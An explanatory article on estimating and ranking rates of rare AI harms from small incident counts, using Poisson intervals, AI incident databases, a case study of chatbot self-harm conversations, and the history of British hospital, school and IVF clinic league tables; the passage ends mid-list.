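# Estimating and ranking the rates of rare AI harms from very small counts

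## What a handful of AI incidents can say about a rate

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. For example, a chatbot might reinforce a user's suicidal thoughts, a driverless taxi might hit a cyclist, or a fraudster might clone a daughter's voice and phone her mother. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from the news, and sort them by kind of harm. Researchers and policymakers use the counts to help decide which kinds to worry about first. A few kinds have hundreds of entries, but others have two, one or none, so a single new case can change the ranking of the rarer ones.

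Epidemiologists, hospital regulators and census offices developed methods for estimating and comparing rates from small counts long before anyone counted AI incidents. Hierarchical Bayesian pooling and small-area estimation estimate the rate for a hospital or district with little data partly from data on the others. Funnel plots show which differences chance alone could produce. These methods rest on a few ideas about counts, chance and exposure.

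### How often and how bad

A harm category is one kind of AI harm in a classification, such as privacy leaks or encouragement of self-harm. Its rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Exposure is the number of opportunities the harm had to occur, such as relevant conversations for a chatbot or miles driven for a car. Two incidents in 500,000 conversations make a rate of 4 per million conversations. The incident count alone is not enough to compare systems, because ten incidents in a thousand uses is a far higher rate than ten in a billion.

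The public databases record incidents but not exposure, so analysts have to estimate exposure separately. This is the main difficulty in the later case of chatbots and self-harm. Exposure is also measured in different units, so ranking a rate per mile against a rate per conversation requires converting both to a common unit, such as incidents per user per year.

Severity, meaning how bad a single incident is, can rank categories in the opposite order from their rates. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten groups. One group has 19 failures in formal records, mostly fabricated citations and quotations in court filings, reports and news articles. Another has 11 incidents involving chatbots and self-harm or violence, several of which concern deaths.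 The first group is larger, but hardly anyone would call it the worse problem. Combining rate and severity in a single ranking requires deciding how many fabricated citations are as bad as one death.

### One incident, and none

Suppose a harm can occur in each of a very large number of uses, with a tiny chance each time, and that one occurrence makes no other more likely. The number of incidents then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. The distribution needs only one input, the mean μ, which equals the true rate times the exposure. The chance of seeing exactly k incidents is

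P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

Under the formula, a category that averages one incident a year has none in 37% of years, one in 37%, two in 18% and three or more in 8%. Two categories with this average will have different counts in 69% of years, so ranking them by count will usually place one above the other even though their rates are equal. Chance matters less as counts grow. The typical chance variation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, which is 10% of the mean when the mean is 100 and 100% when the mean is 1.

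An exact interval gives the values of μ that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For one incident, the lower end of a 95% interval is the mean at which one or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time. That chance is 1 − e^(−μ), which equals 0.025 when μ is about 0.03 (0.0253 before rounding). The upper end is the mean at which one or no incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time. That chance is (1 + μ) · e^(−μ), which equals 0.025 when μ is about 5.6. A single incident is therefore compatible with any mean from 0.03 to 5.6, a range whose top is about 220 times its bottom.

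"Exact" means that both ends come from the Poisson formula itself. The usual shortcut, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, would give −0.96 to 2.96 here, but a mean can't be negative. The 95% means that if people built intervals this way many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

Seeing no incidents still limits how high the rate is likely to be. The chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ reaches 3.0. Any larger mean would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time, so 3 is a one-sided upper 95% bound. This gives the rule of three, by which the rate could still be as high as 3/n after n uses without an incident. A two-sided interval, with 2.5% on each side, would have an upper limit of 3.7 instead of 3. After half a million uses without an incident, the rate could still be as high as 6 per million, which would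 mean 6,000 incidents a year in a service with a billion uses a year.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but AI incidents often aren't, because one faulty update reaches every user at once. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports an estimate that, after an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images per hour. A database could record that as one incident or as thousands. When harms cluster, the intervals above are too narrow.

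### Where the counts come from

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors merge reports about the same event into one numbered entry. A few people do much of the work. The database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, anonymous contributors with 156, and the next named person with 93. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), most submitters send in an article they happened to come across rather than searching systematically. The same paper counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Entry numbers have since passed 1,780, according to the database's *Large language model developers* page, though they are only a rough guide to the total.

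The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and almost fully automatic monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events and passes on those that involve AI. Language models then sort these events into incidents, in which harm occurred, hazards, in which it plausibly could, and unrelated news. The page gives the yield from roughly 1,000 AI events a day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event, so a long-running story can count more than once.

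In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 18,935 entries, including both incidents and hazards. In an incident dated 10 November, an employee of South Korea's procurement service uploaded photographs of 189 committee members to ChatGPT. In a hazard entry with the same date, the head of Germany's employment agency predicted that AI could lead to the loss of 800,000 jobs in the country over fifteen years. Each adds one to the total. Earlier in 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework* reported that 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 entries, more than a third, were hazards.

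*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as a manually curated list that includes controversies as well as incidents. The repository's definition, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reproduces, includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The most recent entry count comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), whose dataset holds 1,478 AIAAIC entries.

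The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its entries from the AI Incident Database (1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*) and uses a language model to classify each by cause, type and severity. Because the tracker collects no incidents itself, agreement between it and the database does not independently confirm either.

The tracker gives the clearest view of how unequal the categories are. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which had 1,498 incidents in seven domains. Malicious actors accounted for 567, most of them fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. There were 314 incidents of system failures, 243 of discrimination and toxicity, 196 of misinformation, and 112 of privacy and security. Human-computer interaction,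 which includes delusions fed by chatbots, had 42, and socioeconomic and environmental harms had 24.

Some of that inequality comes from the news and the people who read it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of company risk disclosures, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large English-speaking AI companies. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, a fair description of what such counts measure.

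After reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the country's local press and worked backwards in time. Judging by the titles in Atherton's roundup, 14 of the 25 incidents in the group for political influence operations come from Kosovo. The group ranks second of ten, but would have 11 incidents and tie for sixth without those 14. Some of them would probably have reached the database anyway, but the group's rank still owes a lot to one editor's search. Atherton warns readers against taking the groups as measures of frequency.

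### How the tracker codes severity

The tracker's language model rates several types of harm separately for each incident, including physical, financial, environmental and privacy harm. The June export has ten types, each with three ratings (direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description), so each incident has 30 ratings. A newer page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative mentions 13 types. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), though the export also contains zeros. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* adapts this scale from work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

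Most severity ratings are low. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues found 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents at level 1 and ten at level 5. For direct environmental harm, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page lists only one incident above negligible. So a category can have few incidents and almost no severe ones.

The levels are ordered, but the distances between them are not fixed, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2, and averages of such ratings mean little. Giudici and colleagues instead use an index of how unevenly a category's incidents are spread over the five levels. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, because nearly all its incidents are rated "negligible". A category with every incident at the same level would score 0.462. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value need not mean greater severity, but they also suggest that high-scoring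 categories may deserve closer attention when setting priorities, which the index does not justify for environmental harm.

The ratings themselves are also not very reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' later consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other. That is reassuring about the models, but the experts' agreement was a low standard to meet.

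### The same harms through three databases

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimated rate depends on the source of the incidents. The paper compiles 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or credibly might have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Exposure is the same whichever database is used, so a rate based on the OECD's entries would be about 24 times one based on the AI Incident Database's. Part of this gap may be an artefact of removing duplicates, because an event recorded in two databases is listed under only one. Even so, a Poisson interval does not account for differences in how the databases collect incidents.

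The table gives their counts by harm to the individual child, for the 1,219 incidents that the coders could classify. The intervals are calculated from these counts using the method above.

| Harm category | Incidents | Exact 95% interval for the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | 433 to 520 |
| Psychological | 409 | 370 to 451 |
| Autonomy | 135 | 113 to 160 |
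| Physical and health | 85 | 68 to 105 |
| Privacy, identity and information security | 75 | 59 to 94 |
| Political and economic | 14 | 7.7 to 23 |
| Financial, property and material | 9 | 4.1 to 17 |
| Intellectual property and creative labour | 8 | 3.5 to 16 |
| Misinformation | 6 | 2.2 to 13 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| Reputational | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but chance can explain much of the difference among the categories at the bottom. For example, the interval for the single reputational incident overlaps the interval for the nine financial ones. The six smallest categories contain 40 incidents in total. If the AI Incident Database had the same mix of harms as the whole corpus, only one or two of its 47 incidents would fall in these six categories, and a researcher who used that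 database alone would find no incidents in most of them.

Small counts also depend heavily on how coders classify each incident. When a weapons detector at a Baltimore-area school mistook a bag of chips for a gun and police handcuffed a student, Jiao and colleagues classified the harm to the student under autonomy, as a loss of rights and freedoms. If they had classified it under human rights, that category's count would have risen from two to three (sorting errors come up again with the 2026 OWASP ranking of AI security risks).

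Counts of zero need the same care. The codebook's "anxiety / distress" type has no incidents among 1,331 cases of harm to children, probably because such cases were coded under another type, "emotional distress". Some harms also never make the news. Jiao and colleagues warn that reporting favours sudden events with legal consequences over slow, private ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot, so their ranking reflects which harms become public.

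### What people knew before they counted

An exact interval uses only the count, but people often know something about the rate before counting any incidents. A prior is the range of plausible values for a quantity before seeing the data, and updating that range with the data gives the posterior.

A deliberately crude example shows how an incident count turns a prior into a posterior. Suppose a harm has a rate of either 1 or 10 per million uses, with a 10% prior chance of the higher rate, based on experience with similar systems. A new system then runs for 200,000 uses, so the expected count is 0.2 under the low rate and 2 under the high one. Each rate's posterior chance is its prior chance times the Poisson probability of the observed count, rescaled so that the two add up to 100%. With no incidents, the chance of the high rate drops from 10% to 2%. With one incident, it rises to 16% instead,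 and with two, to 65%.

The prior matters about as much as the event. Someone who began at even odds would give the high rate a 62% probability after one incident, while the first person gave it 16%. With 20 million uses, the two would come to agree, because the expected count would be 20 under the low rate and 200 under the high rate, and hardly any count is plausible under both.

When counts are small, estimates depend a good deal on the prior, so it needs to be defensible. The other categories are an obvious place to look for one. Borrowing from them is easiest to justify when the categories are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests a higher rate in one than in another. One way to check is to hide the category names. If someone who can see the names would predict different rates from someone who can't, the categories aren't exchangeable. Twenty similar schools using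 the same homework chatbot would probably pass this test, but fraud and environmental damage would not, because people expect fraud to be more common.

### Two ways to be wrong

If ten harm categories have equal exposure and each has a true mean of one incident a year, at least one of them will record three or more incidents in 57% of years. Anyone who reads the counts as rates will overestimate that category's rate by a factor of at least three, and may write rules or move staff in response. The count will probably fall the next year with or without the rules, so people may wrongly credit the rules for the drop.

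Now suppose one of the ten categories has a true mean of three incidents a year. It will have one incident or none in 20% of years. It will rank first alone in only 44% of years, and at least one of the safer categories will outrank it in 35%. Even when it does come first, an analyst who distrusts small counts may dismiss it, which is a serious mistake if its incidents are deaths. Shrinkage moves estimates based on small counts towards a common value, as the Scottish lip-cancer data will illustrate. This makes analysts less likely to mistake a chance high count for a high rate, but it can make them more likely to overlook a category that truly is worse than the others.

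## Chatbots and self-harm: two recorded cases and millions of conversations

The AI Incident Database lists two cases for 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and six colleagues, estimates that American users had about 2.4 million such conversations that year. The figures differ partly because both database cases are deaths, while the estimate counts conversations with a poor reply, whatever the user did afterwards. They also differ because other people see few of these conversations. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Such a case usually reaches a database only if someone finds the conversation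 and a journalist writes about it.

### A question that fixes the exposure

Mengesha and colleagues put every question in the same form: among subjects that meet some opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in a timeframe? Here the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity is that the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025. The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. A narrower question, such as one about teenagers and completed suicides, would have few full matches in a database and many partial ones, such as adult cases and suicide attempts.

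The analyst next estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source. In tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources, and in tier 3, experts supply a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The result has the same confidence level as the weaker estimate.

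Driverless cars show how this works with fairly good data. US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, whose records include 537 matching incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues use industry figures to estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. No regulator collects chatbot conversations, so the self-harm estimate relies on tier 2.

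### What the twelve entries for 2025 counted

Mengesha and colleagues counted recorded harms by having a language model read the database's entries, decide which ones matched the question, and estimate the fewest and most harms each could represent. The model found two full matches in 2024, representing two harms, and twelve in 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve are individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three are reports of safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give bad replies. The last three are composites, which record many events or a general warning as a single entry. Two of these account for nearly all of the increase in estimated harms.

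One case is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, about "at least 10,000" chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and the sexualization of minors. The figure counts chatbot personas, not conversations or people harmed, and most of the personas may have nothing to do with self-harm. It comes from Graphika, a company that studies online communities. According to the news site CyberScoop, it refers to personas advertised as sexualized minors. Graphika's *Infographic* also includes chatbots that engage in "harmful role-play".

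The other case is *Incident 1253* in the AI Incident Database. It records a disclosure by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. This counts users in distress, including those to whom ChatGPT replied well, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. The same disclosure supplies the key percentage in the study's main estimate. Mengesha and colleagues note that the database counts point in the same direction as that estimate, but the two are not fully independent because both draw on this disclosure.

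The OECD monitor has more of these entries, with eight full matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates, only one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. A later entry, the OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), is a typical composite, a single entry for a study of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users.

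Without the composites and safety tests, the AI Incident Database has two cases in 2024 and six in 2025. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the 2025 underlying mean to the 2024 one runs from about 0.5 to 30. If exposure tripled, as the study estimates, the change in the rate per conversation could be anywhere from a four-fifths fall to a tenfold rise. The study's procedure for reading trends from a database gives no result when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 has only two.

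### From 0.15% of users to 4 million conversations

The main estimate therefore makes almost no use of the database. It starts from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which puts the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. Mengesha and colleagues apply this figure to all chatbots and to both years, in these steps:

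1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. Steady growth fills in the months between.
2. About 18% of them were in the United States, which makes 25 million in January 2024.
3. ChatGPT had about 75% of web traffic to the main AI services early on and about 60% later. Dividing by its share gives the US users of all chatbots: 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
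4. Of 34 million users, 0.15% is 51,000 a week, or about 220,000 a month. By December 2025 the monthly figure is about 1.6 million.
5. Adding up the months gives roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
6. The last step multiplies each month's conversations by an assumed share of undesired replies. This is 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, and 8% from October, after an update to it.

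The table follows these steps, with 2025 split at the points where the assumed share changes.

| Period | Conversations seeking support | Assumed share of undesired replies | Conversations with an undesired reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
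| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% on average | 4 million |

Exposure tripled and harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per exposure fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. An error in the 0.15% figure would not change this trend if the figure were off by the same factor in both years. If the true share were 0.05%, for example, all the conversation counts would shrink by two-thirds and their ratios would stay the same. But OpenAI published the figure only once, in October 2025, and nobody outside the company knows whether it also held in early 2024.

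The annual totals don't show how much the count changed within 2025. On the study's assumptions, conversations with an undesired reply rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 620,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December. Comparing only the two annual totals would suggest that total harm was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal inside a period. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) offers a little outside support for a peak in mid-2025. It examined 185 reports of psychological harm and found that onset was concentrated in the second and third quarters of that year. However, the people in that dataset had chosen to come forward, and their harms were not limited to self-harm.

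### Four trajectories and "unclassifiable"

The study sorts each question into one of four trajectories. Exposure and harm per exposure both rise in an *escalating* trajectory and both fall in a *receding* one. In a *mitigating* trajectory, exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and in a *concentrating* one, exposure falls but harm per exposure rises. The self-harm estimates fit the mitigating trajectory.

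To allow for error, the analyst gives each of the four estimates (harm H and exposure E in years 1 and 2) an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many sets of values from these ranges and calculates, for each set,

trend in harm per exposure = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

For the estimates themselves, this is 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, the logarithm of 0.56. Any trend between −0.05 and 0.05 counts as flat, and a draw with a flat trend is unclassifiable.

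Mengesha and colleagues used a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these factors, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are flat. They then move more weight to "unclassifiable" if the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. Only the difference between the shares pointing each way, here a little under 70%, stays classifiable. The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating, with none on the other two trajectories. On the same inputs, the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is above 80%. The published 58.6% is lower because of the weight moved to "unclassifiable".

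The uncertainty factors are judgements, not estimates from an error model, and the result is sensitive to them. If the factor for harm were 1.5, the weight on "mitigating" would be about 79%. If it were 3, that weight would drop to about 39%, and "unclassifiable" would have the largest weight, at 49%.

The calculation is too cautious in one respect, because it draws harm and exposure independently, as if their errors were unrelated. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a share of undesired replies, so an error in the number of users would change both together and barely affect their ratio. Nearly all the real uncertainty about harm per exposure comes from the share of undesired replies.

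### How often ChatGPT replied badly

That share comes from tests on difficult conversations. In OpenAI's automated tests on self-harm and suicide, the August version of GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 77% of the time and the updated version 91%, so 23% and 9% of replies were undesired, close to the assumed 20% and 8%. But OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help "9% of the time", as if that were the everyday rate.

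A reply can also be undesired without encouraging self-harm, because OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another on which were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

A chatbot's measured failure rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model responded inappropriately to 1.3% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 22% of longer test conversations. The rate was 27% when the model had to continue real conversations that older models had begun, sometimes badly. If only 1% of ordinary conversations went wrong, 120,000 of the 12 million in 2025 would include a bad reply, rather than 4 million.

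The 0.15% could also be far from the true share. OpenAI finds these conversations with an automated classifier and mentions a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged). When the real cases are this rare, even a low rate of false flags can outnumber them. Suppose 0.05% of users have such conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI gives no precision or recall figures for its 0.15% and says that its estimates may change materially.

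The 0.15% figure may also be too low for this purpose. It covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the study's question includes anyone who seeks support over self-harm. It also counts users rather than conversations, and one user may have several such conversations in a week.

If the true share were 0.05% and the failure rate 1%, the 2025 estimate would fall from 4 million to 40,000. That hundredfold range is exactly at the limit above which the study's tiers prescribe abstention. The trend seems more reliable than the level, because a constant exaggeration cancels out when one year's estimate is divided by the other's.

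Even the trend is less certain in its earlier part. The assumed fall from 20% to 8% is a 60% reduction, close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI independently estimated in real use. There is less evidence for the earlier fall, from 60% to 20%. Mengesha and colleagues had no data on models before GPT-4o, the default before GPT-5, and OpenAI reported some results only as graphs or relative changes. When clinicians compared replies from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 on hard self-harm conversations, they found 52% fewer undesired replies from the newer model, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would mean 87% fewer.

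If we replace the study's shares after July 2025 with a 52% reduction, harm per exposure would fall to about 0.7 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56. "Unclassifiable" would get about 55% of the weight and "mitigating" about a third. There would be more than three times as many bad conversations in December 2025 as in January 2024, whereas under the study's assumptions the two months have about the same number.

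### One average for every user and every chatbot

ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so a growing part of the estimate applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' products. Google's Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, had no published equivalent of the 0.15% figure as of May 2026. The study also uses a fixed American share of ChatGPT users, 18%, for the whole period. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes an increasingly global user base, so American use may have grown less than the 18% assumption implies.

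Risk varies at least as much between users as between chatbots. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users with different vulnerabilities. The user's profile strongly affected whether a conversation stayed safe, drifted into lasting risk or recovered after a bad start.

Most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers, who are also drawn to companion apps, where users talk to invented characters. The largest of these apps, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such characters tend to agree with users and validate their thinking, and suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for these platforms.

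A single average could hide a serious deterioration in either group. Suppose a tenth of the conversations took place on companion apps, where the share of bad replies rose from 60% to 90%, and the share fell from 60% to 27% everywhere else. The overall share would still fall to 33%, as in the study, and the classification would be "mitigating".

OpenAI can now report on teenagers separately because, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically places users it believes to be under 18 in their own version of ChatGPT. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent. This is good evidence that a safeguard failed, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate, because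 nobody knows how often real teenagers have such conversations.

### Newer figures from the companies

As of December 2026, OpenAI's 0.15% still seems to be the only public figure of its kind. Anthropic has published how often its models respond well to messages about self-harm, but not how often users send them. It has also measured some related problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. These rates have a proper denominator, but they measure the potential for harm, and for different kinds of harm.

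The companies hold more data than they release. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report on a document that an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice. A similar count of self-harm conversations, broken down by month, country and age group, would replace most of the assumptions in the six steps above.

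### When the answer is to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many large financial companies suffer data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. It was unclear even whether this harm was rising or falling. In data from the telecommunications company Verizon, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. If the mean had stayed the same, Poisson variation would almost never produce counts as far apart as 117 and 50. A more likely reason is that different firms contribute data to Verizon each year, and most of the sector's breaches have no recorded company size.

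None of the sources separates breaches by whether the attackers used AI, so the study had to assume that practically all sophisticated attackers do. Exposure was even harder to measure, because it should be the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed or went unnoticed, and attackers don't report their attempts. The study abstained because it could not establish the trend in either breaches or exposure.

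For investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices), both trends probably point upwards, but we can't tell which is steeper. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report counts those that mention AI, about 4,400, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation.

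As for exposure, security companies report increases in deepfakes ranging from 300% to 1,300%, but these figures measure different things over different periods. The number of Americans online is well known but would be a poor substitute, because it has hardly changed since 2023. Dividing complaints by it would make any rise in complaints look like a rise in danger per person exposed, even if scammers had only sent more messages.

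Abstaining is more useful than guessing because it shows which number is missing, and it is different from reporting a rate of zero. For scams, the missing number is how many people the scammers approached. For cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues think government authorities may already have enough data for an answer, since financial companies have to disclose breaches to them.

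## British fertility clinics: how uncertain a rank is

Fertility clinics are easier to compare than chatbots because they record every treatment they start and every birth that follows. The exposure is therefore known, and the success rate is births divided by treatments. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (1998), the statisticians Clare Marshall and David Spiegelhalter used such records to test a ranking of 52 British clinics. The clinics' success rates clearly differed, but most of their ranks were very uncertain.

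### How Britain came to rank hospitals and schools

Florence Nightingale got London hospitals to publish their death rates in the 1860s, but the series covered only five years. *To Publish or Not?* (Mason and Street, 2004) attributes its end to the cost of compiling the figures and opposition from doctors. Death rates for English hospitals next became public in 1992, in a large set of health indicators that almost nobody read. When *The Times* turned them into a league table in 1993, hospitals and health authorities rang the paper to ask where the numbers had come from. Pontefract General Infirmary came last for general surgery, with 95.5% more deaths than expected for its mix of patients.

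School tables got far more attention. In June 1992 the education secretary, John Patten, told Parliament that parents had "a right to know" what schools were achieving, and promised comparative exam tables for that November (Hansard, 1992). By 1994 the government was distributing more than a million copies a year, according to a minister's answer (Hansard, 1994), and had just added national tables for hospitals and ambulance services. The hospital tables mainly covered measures such as waiting times and cancelled operations. Scotland went further that year and published outcomes such as deaths after a heart attack, with a warning against reading them as a league table.

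In 1998 the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, found three doctors guilty of serious professional misconduct over children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. In response, the health secretary promised that mortality tables would reveal such problems early, and the government began publishing them in 1999.

### Chance, intake and order

Harvey Goldstein, a statistician who worked on education, and Spiegelhalter had already described what could go wrong with rankings in a paper they read to the Royal Statistical Society in November 1995. The paper, published the next year as *League tables and their limitations*, covered sampling error, differences in intake and the interpretation of ranks.

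Sampling error matters because the same school or hospital would have had different results that year with a different group of pupils or patients. Bird, Cox and colleagues (2005), in *Performance indicators*, reproduce a chart from the 1996 paper that ranks 15 Scottish health authorities by teenage conception rate. Shetland and Lothian both had 8.6 conceptions per thousand girls. But Shetland's rate came from only 1,512 girls and about 13 conceptions, so its exact 95% interval runs from 4.6 to 14.7 per thousand, which includes the observed rates of 13 of the 15 authorities. Lothian had 35,233 girls, and its interval of 7.7 to 9.6 includes the rates of only five authorities.

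A school that admits strong pupils will get good exam results even if its teaching is no better than other schools'. The remedy is to compare pupils who started from a similar level. Before the first school tables came out, an MP asked for tables that reflected schools' social mix, and a minister replied that the department would look at improvements in future years (Hansard (1992)). According to *Statistical information and educational outcomes*, the government rejected attempts to put the averages in context.

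Adjusting for intake doesn't produce a single correct ranking either. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2013) describes an analysis of inner London secondary schools that adjusted for pupils' earlier attainment. The correlation between schools' effects on mathematics and English results was only about 0.1, so a school's rank in one subject barely predicted its rank in the other.

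Some institution always ranks last, even if all of them are equally good. Bird and colleagues suggest asking whether the lowest-ranked institution is worse than we would expect the worst of that many institutions to be. A rank also doesn't show the size of the gaps, so first and second place can be very close or far apart.

### Eighteen unusual clinics

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising eggs outside the body and transferring the embryos to the womb. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), publishes each clinic's live birth rate per treatment started. In the 1990s it adjusted these rates for factors such as the patient's age, the cause of infertility and the number of earlier attempts. The 52 clinics started 25,730 treatments between April 1994 and March 1995, of which 14.5% led to a live birth. The clinics' adjusted rates ranged from 4.9%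 to 23.7%.

A common rule is to review a clinic if its 95% interval excludes the national average. This rule picked out 18 of the 52 clinics, eight with low rates and ten with high ones. If all 52 had been average, it would have picked out only two or three by chance, so some of the differences must have been real. But better treatment may not explain them. The fertility specialist Robert Winston thought the adjustment for patients' risk was insufficient.

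### Ten thousand rankings

To find out how much the ranks could be trusted, Marshall and Spiegelhalter ranked the clinics 10,000 times by computer. They explain the method with three invented clinics. Clinic A has a success rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 5%. Clinic B has 5% (3% to 7%) and clinic C has 6% (3% to 10%). The procedure goes as follows:

1. Describe the plausible true rates of each clinic by a bell-shaped curve. For clinic A the curve has its centre at 4% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.
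2. Draw one rate at random from each curve. Values near the centre come up most often.
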